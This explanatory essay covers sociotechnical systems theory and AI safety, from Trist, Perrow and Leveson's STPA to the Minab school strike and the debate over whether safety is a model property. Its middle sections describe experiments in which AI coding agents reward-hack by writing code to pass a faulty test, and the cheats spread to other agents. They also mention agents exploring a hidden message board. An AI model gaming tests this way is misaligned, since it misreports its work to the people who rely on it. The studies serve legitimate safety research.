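Trist's colleague Fred Emery later named the underlying principle **joint optimization**. Machines follow natural laws, while people have purposes of their own, but neither can produce anything without the other, so an organization that perfects only one side gets a worse result overall. The result can be written as F(*t*, *s*), where *t* is the choice of machinery and *s* is the organization of the work. Engineers who pick the best *t* on paper and then fit *s* around it will often miss the pair that gives the highest F. This notation simplifies the problem, because defining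 F requires deciding how to weigh output against job satisfaction, and a mine manager and a miner may weigh them differently.

That choice helps explain why the approach rarely lasted. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* reports that many companies tried it in the 1970s but few had any long-term success, because bureaucracy seemed safer. When Trist asked a union leader in Ahmedabad, India, why group working had not spread from one successful textile company to the others, the leader replied that the other owners did not want to share power. Such setbacks show that knowing about a bad fit between machines and people is not enough to get it corrected, though they don't show that the theory was wrong about machines and people.

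The Tavistock researchers also borrowed the idea of an open system from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An open system, such as a living cell, stays steady only by exchanging things with its surroundings. A workplace is an open system too, so a good arrangement inside it can fail because of events outside. In the 1970s researchers helped set up a self-managing section in an American coal mine, with good results for productivity and safety. But other miners came to resent the section's privileges, the union split over this, and the attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed.

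### Accidents without a broken part

The coal studies were mainly about output and morale. Safety became a central concern through the study of disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see or foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely causes further problems, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way that baffled the operators. More safety devices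 may not help, since each adds new interactions. Perrow therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, borrow Perrow's idea that failure is a normal behavior of such systems, but they are more optimistic about preventing it. They call it a misconception that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. A government may have to forbid a technology if its dangerous interactions are unforeseeable, but if someone usually foresees them, it can try to give that person the power to stop a launch. The *Challenger* case supports the second view, though hindsight makes the right warnings look easier to recognize than they were,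 because organizations hear many warnings and people remember best the ones that came true.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains accidents differently. In her view, an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part breaks. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The lander's legs sent a brief false signal as they unfolded, the software treated the signal as a touchdown, and the engines shut off while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had told the programmers to expect the signal.

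Safety is therefore an **emergent property**, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and can't be determined by examining any one part. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks, but has to know what the valve is connected to before saying whether the plant is safe. Improving a part can even make the whole more dangerous. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives the example of a highly reliable AI system whose operators are untrained and inattentive. Together they can produce a culture of complacency, which nobody could have found by examining the AI alone.

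The claim that no part failed needs qualification. Kroll and colleagues use the example of Chernobyl, where they note that investigators found no specific component failure. But they also mention poorly recorded changes to the reactor's control rods and design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored. A badly designed rod works only in the sense that it meets a bad specification. An inspector with a better specification might have rejected the rod without studying Soviet society, although explaining why nobody had written that specification may require such study.

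### Leveson's method, step by step

Leveson turned this account into a procedure called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A case that Flehmig and colleagues use for another purpose can illustrate it. Workers are pumping liquid hydrogen into a ship as fuel. An AI system predicts whether, within 200 seconds, leaked hydrogen will become concentrated enough to burn, and warns the operators in a control room. If the gas reaches that concentration, an automatic system shuts everything down, which is costly.

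The analysts begin with the **losses** they want to prevent, such as deaths, damage to the ship and needless shutdowns. They then name the **hazards**, the system states that could lead to a loss. Here the main hazard is a flammable cloud near people or equipment. From each hazard they derive a safety constraint, for example that leaked hydrogen must never reach a flammable concentration.

Next they draw the **controllers** and the links between them. The operators control the pumps and valves, the automatic system can override the operators, and managers control the operators through training and procedures. Commands run downward in the diagram and **feedback** runs upward. The AI's warning is feedback to the operators, and reports of near misses are feedback to the managers. Every controller also has a picture of what is going on, which Leveson calls a process model. An operator who wrongly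 believes the valve is closed will act on that belief.

The analysts then go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson lists four ways:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed. The operators fail to stop the pump during a leak.
- The controller gives a command that causes a hazard. Someone opens a valve while the hose is loose.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The operators stop the pump after 200 seconds have already passed.
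- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. They turn off the ventilation before the gas has cleared.

Finally, the analysts work out why a sensible person or a working machine might do each of these things. A small sensor fault and an operator's slight doubts about the AI may together lead the operator to ignore a correct warning. Managers who reward fast refuelling may have encouraged those doubts. The analysis ends with a list of requirements, each assigned to someone who can meet it. For example, managers might be required to investigate every warning that operators overrode.

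STPA identifies dangers but does not measure them, so Flehmig and colleagues propose a way to quantify them. Engineers usually describe risk as a set of triples, R = {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}, where *s* is an accident scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* its consequences. The proposal combines this with a score for "socio-technical alignment", which ranges from just above 0 to 2. A score below 1 reduces the calculated risk, and a score above 1 increases it.

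The proposal is less exact than it sounds, because it does not specify the function that would turn an organization's training and culture into a score. If the score works as a multiplier, even the worst-run control room could at most double the risk. The method may also count the same weakness twice, because operators who ignore warnings make accidents more likely, which *f* should already include. For now, the method is more useful for deciding which safeguards to build than for comparing the total risk of two systems.

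### How the theory reached AI

Computer scientists build programs by abstraction, treating each component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what lies around it. Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this habit misleads people who try to build fair algorithms. They described five "traps":

- The *framing* trap is to leave out part of the system that decides whether the outcome is fair. A developer might test a bail algorithm for fairness without asking whether judges follow its scores.
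- The *portability* trap is to move a tool to a new setting and assume that it will work the same way there.
- The *formalism* trap is to expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness, when they dispute its meaning, as the four measures in Amsterdam's welfare test illustrate.
- The *ripple effect* trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behavior of the people who use it.
- The *solutionism* trap is to forget that the best answer may involve no new technology.

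The traps are warnings rather than a procedure. A developer who reads about the framing trap knows that the frame is too small but not how large to make it. Roel Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly fills this gap by drawing seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. One is to keep the beliefs of designers, operators and affected people about a system consistent. Another is that because software is easy to change, developers are tempted to keep adding functions until nobody can say what the whole system will do.

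By then official bodies had begun to use the word "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, quote the US standards agency NIST, which in 2023 called AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature". They complain that policymakers often leave the term undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss problems that seem too messy for engineers. They argue that the term, properly used, widens responsibility, because developers must answer for how their products behave after release and not only for whether the code runs. They still regard technical tests as necessary.

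Chen and Metcalf tell a neater version of the coal story than Trist does, in which a mine owner hired the Tavistock researchers and their theory helped repair the damage. In Trist's account, the state owned the mines and its officials shut down the research. This difference matters for policy because a regulator who expects organizations to welcome such an analysis will be badly prepared for those that do not.

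Kroll and colleagues concentrate on organizations of that kind. They list six lessons from past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn: organizations misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff, for instance, ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. To illustrate the last lesson, they cite the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognize the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that seldom needed help. People do this job badly because their attention fades when they are not in control.

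They find the same habits in AI companies, where teams treat benchmark scores as proof of safety and safety reviewers lack the power to veto a release. People dispute whether safety can be judged from the model alone, but the point about vetoes holds either way, because a test cannot protect anyone if managers release a product that fails it. They are also wary of documentation and audits, which can turn into rituals that change nothing.

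As is common in research on disasters, they chose cases that ended badly, but many organizations rush their work and discourage bad news without causing a catastrophe. The six lessons are therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely an accident is, though they are still a good guide to what to investigate.

Kroll and colleagues give one example of success from within the technology industry. Large internet companies use an "error budget" to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and once a service exceeds it, new features have to wait. Managers can override the rule, but they face consequences for doing so, such as a formal review. The arrangement works partly because downtime loses the company money. Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation will be needed to motivate companies when other people bear the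 harm.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Its account of the targeting relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, so those details are provisional.

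The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's military. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, states that US Central Command (Centcom) set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Centcom runs US operations in the Middle East. Its staff used Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and track targets. The table shows the chain of control from the intelligence to the final decisions, as the Los Angeles Times reports it.

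| Controller | Reported action | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Classified the site years earlier as a military facility | One analyst noted changes there in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database |
| Centcom's targeting staff | Fed the site into Maven among other potential targets | Some expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team | Did not review the site | Cuts had reduced the team from 10 people to 1, and planners had not involved it |
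| Commanders | Received the site as a recommended target for the first day | The old classification was still uncorrected |
| The Trump administration | Demanded an overwhelming assault, with over 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours | The order shortened the time for final checks |

In Leveson's terms, the loss is the death of civilians, and the hazard is an approved target that civilians are using. The safety constraint is that somebody must confirm what a site is used for before anyone approves a strike on it. According to the reports, control over this hazard broke down in several ways. Nobody asked the civilian-harm team to review the site. The checks that did take place had to fit a compressed schedule, and Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The site's classification should have been under continual review but had gone uncorrected for years.

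The staff's beliefs about Maven were probably as important as the software. Some of them thought it would catch stale data, and the Los Angeles Times could not establish why. Palantir said there is no evidence that its software failed in the strike, and that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting weak intelligence. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. Palantir's statement and the officials' complaint of overreliance can both be correct, because Maven may have done everything the contract required while staff relied on it for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

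Minab is an imperfect example of an accident without a broken part, because the database entry was wrong. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed play markings on the ground. Anyone who had compared the target list with recent images could have found the mistake without analysing the whole chain. Analysing the whole chain helps explain why nobody did, and why a test of Maven alone might have missed the problem.

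It is still unclear how much AI is to blame. Misidentification is an old danger in war, and a review by the civilian-harm team might not have caught this case either. By speeding up the work, Maven may have given people fewer chances to have doubts, but the published accounts do not show whether anyone would have used those chances. According to one person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the underlying intelligence, and these have already caught some anomalies. This repair to one component seems useful, but it could also encourage staff to rely on Maven even more unless someone makes clear what the new functions do not check.

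The Pentagon's findings would settle some of these questions, but by mid-October it had not published them. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a general from outside Centcom would lead the investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). By September officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in October that it would not be released until after November 3 at the earliest. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

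Without waiting for the Pentagon, investigators appointed by the United Nations found in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That duty belongs to the state as a whole, so the finding does not require dividing the fault between Maven and its users. A body trying to prevent another such strike would need to know how the fault divides, but most of the records are inside the Pentagon.

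### Where the system ends

Kroll and colleagues define an AI system so broadly that it includes "cultural practices and beliefs" and "political-economic forces". If staffing cuts and presidential orders are part of the system behind a missile strike, it is hard to see what would fall outside it. Critics can fairly object that a regulator cannot inspect, license or correct a system that has no boundary.

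Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the part people play at every stage of AI's design and use, object even to calling AI "embedded" in society. The word suggests a finished machine placed in a society that existed without it. This is a fair criticism of how people talk about where AI comes from, but the word describes some situations well. A hospital that buys a model developed in another country receives a finished product made by people who may never have seen its wards, which is why the portability trap is a danger.

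System safety analysts include only as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace its paths to the losses they have named. This answers the objection that a sociotechnical system has no boundary. For the deaths at Minab, they would include the unconnected database and the reduced civilian-harm team but not Maven's electricity use, although that is also an effect of the software. An analyst concerned with emissions would draw a different boundary for the same software. The boundary depends on the analyst's purpose, but once the analyst has named the loss, others can check whether a given part lies on a path to it.

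This is a good answer, but losses do not fully fix the boundary, because each cause has earlier causes. The cut in civilian-harm staff can be traced to Hegseth, then to the president who appointed him, and eventually to the voters. Analysts need a rule for stopping, and a sensible one is to stop at the last controller whom the users of the analysis can influence. Carlucci and colleagues followed a rule of this kind when they stopped at the edge of the AI company. Analysts can also use Herbert Simon's concept of near-decomposability to leave out a part whose links to the rest are weak.

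Someone also has to choose which losses the analysis will cover. Coal managers counted lost output more readily than lost autonomy, and Amsterdam's officials had to decide whose needless investigations to count. The analysis may leave out injuries to people who were absent when the losses were chosen. The method works best for losses that can be dated and counted, such as a death or a leak. It helps less when a harm builds up over years and people cannot agree that they have lost anything.

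## When a part of a system can be judged on its own

Anyone who judges one part of a system on its own assumes that its links to the rest are weak. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained when that assumption is safe, using the example of a building that slowly settles to one temperature.

### Rooms and cubicles

Suppose a building's outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will have almost the same temperature after a few hours, although one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

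Simon concluded that, over a short period, each room behaves almost as if the other rooms did not exist. Over a long period, the other rooms do affect it, but only in aggregate, so an observer needs one thermometer per room and can ignore the cubicles. A system with these two properties is nearly decomposable.

The mathematics came from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961). A table can show how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed next to each other. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. An analyst can treat such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus one overall system that has a single variable for each subsystem.

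How small ε must be depends on how much error the analyst will accept. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) points out that a weak enough link can be ignored under any standard short of perfect accuracy. It adds that the theorems had been proved only for linear relations, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the error to the strongest link between the parts and to the parts' internal structure.

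Simon thought most organizations were nearly decomposable, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and deals regularly with few colleagues. Departmental boundaries then work like the walls between rooms. But a mass communication can reach any number of people at once, and a file that every AI agent in a team reads is more like that than a conversation. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, calls Simon's picture of social life significantly incomplete because it leaves out later work on complex adaptive systems, whose members keep adjusting to one another. AI agents that copy each other's work form such a system.

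### An illustration with two parts

In an example with invented numbers, two parts, A and B, each keep half of their own disturbance at every step and receive a fraction *e* of the other's. The disturbance could be a fault, a false belief or a bad habit.

A (next step) = 0.5 × A + *e* × B

B (next step) = 0.5 × B + *e* × A

Adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the joint disturbance, A + B, by 0.5 + *e*. If an inspector tests A alone with a disturbance of 100, the disturbance falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. B gives the same result on its own, so both parts pass. The table shows what happens if someone then connects them and disturbs A by 100.

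| Link (*e*) | Multiplier per step | Total after 1 step | Total after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tested apart) | 0.50 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 51 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 110 | 259 |

With *e* = 0.01, the separate tests are almost exactly right. With *e* = 0.4, they correctly predict that the disturbance will die away but greatly underestimate how long it will take. With *e* = 0.6, the disturbance grows by 10 percent a step, although neither part has changed since it passed its test. At the first step, A falls to 50, as the inspector expects, but B rises to 60. At the second step, B passes enough back to raise A to 61.

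Even a weak link can make a disturbance grow if parts recover slowly or have many neighbors. If each part kept 99.5 percent of its disturbance, a link of 0.01 would give a multiplier of 1.005, and the disturbance would slowly grow. If 52 parts each kept half of their own disturbance and received 0.01 of each other part's, the multiplier would be 0.5 + 51 × 0.01, or 1.01. Separate tests are therefore most reliable when parts recover quickly and have few neighbors. A misleading test is more dangerous if the system is also tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense.

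### Cheating alone and in company

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured links of this kind between AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

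Vaid registered the design and predictions of each of the 17 experiments in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. More than 80 percent of that total ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also produced all the results in this table.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
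| Team's record of submissions, still empty | 33% |
| Team's record, with honest work only | 4% |
| Team's record, with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Network of 256, no cheating neighbor | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |

The jump from 7 to 94 percent overstates the influence of teammates. A third of the team agents cheated before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence. A fairer comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The effect of going from none to one was still very large, raising cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17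 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because its acceptance implies that cheating is allowed and partly because it shows them how to cheat. Rejection removes the first reason, but agents can still see code that passes the test.

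Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had written in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, or by roughly 40 percent a round. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule instead of copying the cheat. How much one agent's cheating affected the others therefore depended on the task as well as on the agents.

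Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbor had. A follow-up experiment may explain why, since 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. In that experiment, the group made cheating more likely even though no teammate had broken a rule.

Because the planted agent never stopped cheating, the networks cannot show whether the habit would have lasted without it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this with chains of agents in which only the first saw the original cheater's code. They also derived a counterpart to 0.5 + *e*, which they call the propagation factor:

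R = *k* × θ / *u*

*k* is the number of earlier submissions that an agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies a cheat when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it solves the task properly when none is a cheat. While cheating is rare, it becomes rarer along the chain if R is below 1 and more common if R is above 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent sees five submissions and copies a lone cheat 6 percent of the time. If it can solve 60 percent of its tasks, R is 0.5 and cheating dies out. If the tasks are harder and it solves only 20 percent, R is 1.5 and cheating spreads, because with fewer honest solutions, cheats make up a larger share of the submissions.

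Hu and colleagues found that honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across their full set of tasks. On hard tasks, however, they estimated a factor above 1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when the code included comments justifying the cheat. Cheating in those chains grew after the original cheater was gone, and the justifications became more persuasive as they passed from agent to agent.

### What a test of one agent misses

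Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses misbehavior that arises when agents work with others. This is true of the usual test, which shows an agent only its task and so leaves out what other agents will send it. But an evaluator can supply that input. Many of these experiments examined one agent at a time, after giving it a record that Vaid had prepared, and an evaluator can likewise estimate θ and *u* without assembling a team.

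To judge an agent on its own, an evaluator has to guess what it will encounter in use. When Hu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten submissions from a cheating agent, it cheated in 0.4 percent of its first attempts. When they also let it revise failed attempts using the error messages, it cheated in about 25 percent of the tasks it had first failed. Developers also rank differently in Hu's experiments and Vaid's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85 percent of the time in Hu's first-attempt test, whereas the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in Vaid's experiments. The models and the cheats were different, so the results do not conflict, but a buyer could not safely infer one from the other. After the test, a developer can also change what agents see by adding a shared memory or new tools, without changing the model.

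*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that safety depends mainly on how agents are connected, not on the properties of each agent. Vaid's results fit that claim poorly. Reshuffling the links between agents changed the share of cheaters from 26 to 34 percent, a difference the experiment had little power to detect, while replacing the model with Claude Opus 5.5 eliminated cheating in the smaller teams. Each agent's susceptibility is a property of a part of the system, and it matters a great deal.

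A group can also fail without anything spreading through it. If one agent can read a customer database but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read the database, they can leak the data only by working together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents can reach a forbidden capability by combining their capabilities, even when neither can reach it alone. Better design of each agent cannot rule this out. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result but notes that an observer who looks at the whole group can treat it as one bigger agent. The group could then be tested as a unit, though it is larger and testing it takes more resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to run such tests even when evaluators have judged each agent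 safe individually.

It is unknown how much of this happens in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a deliberate flaw, so the results do not show how often a first cheat would appear without being planted or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread in the same way. Real incidents are also hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* observes that the OpenAI agents that found the hidden message board in July were probably already exploring ways to cheat. They may have influenced one another, or the board may have brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

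The experiments also suggest how designers could better separate the parts of a system. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the earlier cheat's influence. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which applies Simon's idea to groups of AI agents, argues more generally that whoever decides how agents share information also decides what each of them perceives. Near-decomposability is therefore partly a design choice, and someone has to be responsible for it.

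### Modules and responsibility

In the two-part illustration, the makers of A and B could each publish an honest test result while nobody measured *e*. Software companies often make this likely through modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts that an engineer can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects and concluded that modularity divides responsibility along with the code. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was someone else's job.

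One participant compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another assembled translation demonstrations from existing components. This participant did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client was ultimately responsible. A third worked on virtual reality for defense customers and was glad that program managers kept engineers out of conversations with users.

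In one case, an engineer took responsibility for how a system would be used after looking beyond her team's module. A client had asked the team for what it called "object tracking" in a garment factory. The engineer watched the training videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the software would report anyone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suspect she may have been the only person to inspect the videos.

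Widder and Nafus describe modularity as an everyday form of the mistaken belief that technology is separable from society. Their interviews are good evidence of how engineers explain their duties, but they cannot show how much harm follows, or whether the same engineers would accept more responsibility in a project without modules. Widder and Nafus acknowledge that profit gives companies a reason to avoid awkward questions however they organize their code.

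One argument for judging parts separately is that nobody could build or inspect a large system without modules. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One joins parts into stable groups of ten and then combines the groups, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. If they have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon also argued that people can understand a complex system because they can study one part while ignoring most of the detail in the others. He thought a system without parts that can be studied this way might largely escape their understanding.

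Vaid's work supports this reply, though it also shows the limits of testing agents alone. Vaid changed one thing at a time, which traced the first cheats to a single sentence and showed that adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86 to 44 percent. Examining the instructions, the record and the model only as a whole would have shown just that the team cheated.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide data, models and tools, lack the modularity of conventional ones. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus, because companies can divide the work into modules even when the parts are not independent. They have divided it as if the links between the parts were weak, but each company's choices still strongly affect everyone else's products. The result, according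 to Hopkins and colleagues, is a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another.

Widder and Nafus consider three remedies. Companies could keep their modules and define more clearly who documents what. They could strengthen the connections between modules, for example by using contracts and having customers ask suppliers how they obtained their data. Or they could give up modularity and build software together with the people it will affect. One team that took the third approach met with community health workers weekly for 19 months, then biweekly for six more, to produce a patient intake form. That may be the best way to make a form for one community, but it is hard to see how a developer could do the same for a model with millions of users.

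Strengthening the connections addresses the problem most directly, because the separate tests leave them out. This doesn't require inspecting everything. One participant's team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a program that finds faces into one that identifies them. Customers could still build the missing parts, but it took more work. In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023), a critic of modularity, still wants regulators to scrutinize components as well as finished systems.

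For risks that arise only when products from several suppliers are combined, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. If a team of coding agents cheated in a real company as they did in Vaid's experiments, this would be the company that chose to let the agents share a record. The supplier of the faulty test and the developer of the model that copies cheats would share responsibility to the extent that they knew of the flaw and could have fixed it. Applying this rule would require records from all three companies, and the business might not have the right to see the other two companies' files.

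## Whether safety can be judged from the model alone

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) rejects the assumption that safety belongs to the model itself, so that a model that is safe in the laboratory stays safe wherever a customer uses it. This matters to a business that cannot see its suppliers' files and has to rely on what they publish, which for an AI model usually includes safety test results. Those results are most useful if the assumption holds.

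### What a model cannot see

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or file. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models write convincing ones, tailored to a particular person using public information. But the email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker adds later without giving it to the model. Developers therefore can't be sure a model won't write phishing emails unless they stop it from writing emails altogether.

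They see the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so to avoid helping one, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

One can write the model's choice as a comparison. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing an innocent one. A model that cannot tell them apart should refuse them all only if

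*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If 1 email request in 1,000 came from a phisher (an invented figure), refusing would make sense only if the harm it prevented outweighed the loss of 999 useful emails. The harm prevented, *H*, is also small here, because a criminal can write the email by hand. The balance is different for sexual images. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual intimate images as an exception to their argument. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off.

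They apply the argument mainly to misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also think studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will trust bad medical or legal advice. They allow some exceptions within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They don't call it useless to test models or train them to refuse.

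They want the main defenses to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity. Hundreds of requests reveal more than a single request does, and an attack that has already happened is evidence of what the user intended.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the blog Jural Networks, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting. He thinks choosing between them takes careful judgment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That criticism fits Narayanan and Kapoor's title better than their text, which allows exceptions. Their question also differs slightly from O'Keefe's. They mostly ask where someone can find out whether an AI is safe, while he asks where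 someone should act to make it safer.

A developer can sensibly act on the model even when the danger depends on who uses it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found that the filtering works but may not last if someone trains the model further. This supports O'Keefe, because nobody can review the accounts of people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the developer's best chance to act is before release.

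Both essays were written when people mostly used models to produce text. A criminal who wants an AI agent to break into a company has to give it access to the company's network, so the agent has far more information than a model that drafts a phishing email. That information still doesn't show whether the company agreed to the attack, because security firms use the same methods as criminals when they break into their clients' networks with permission. The information can also be wrong, as it was in the test break-outs of 2026.

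### A network with no planted way in

The strongest evidence for testing models comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AISI tests hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no route planted for an attacker to find.

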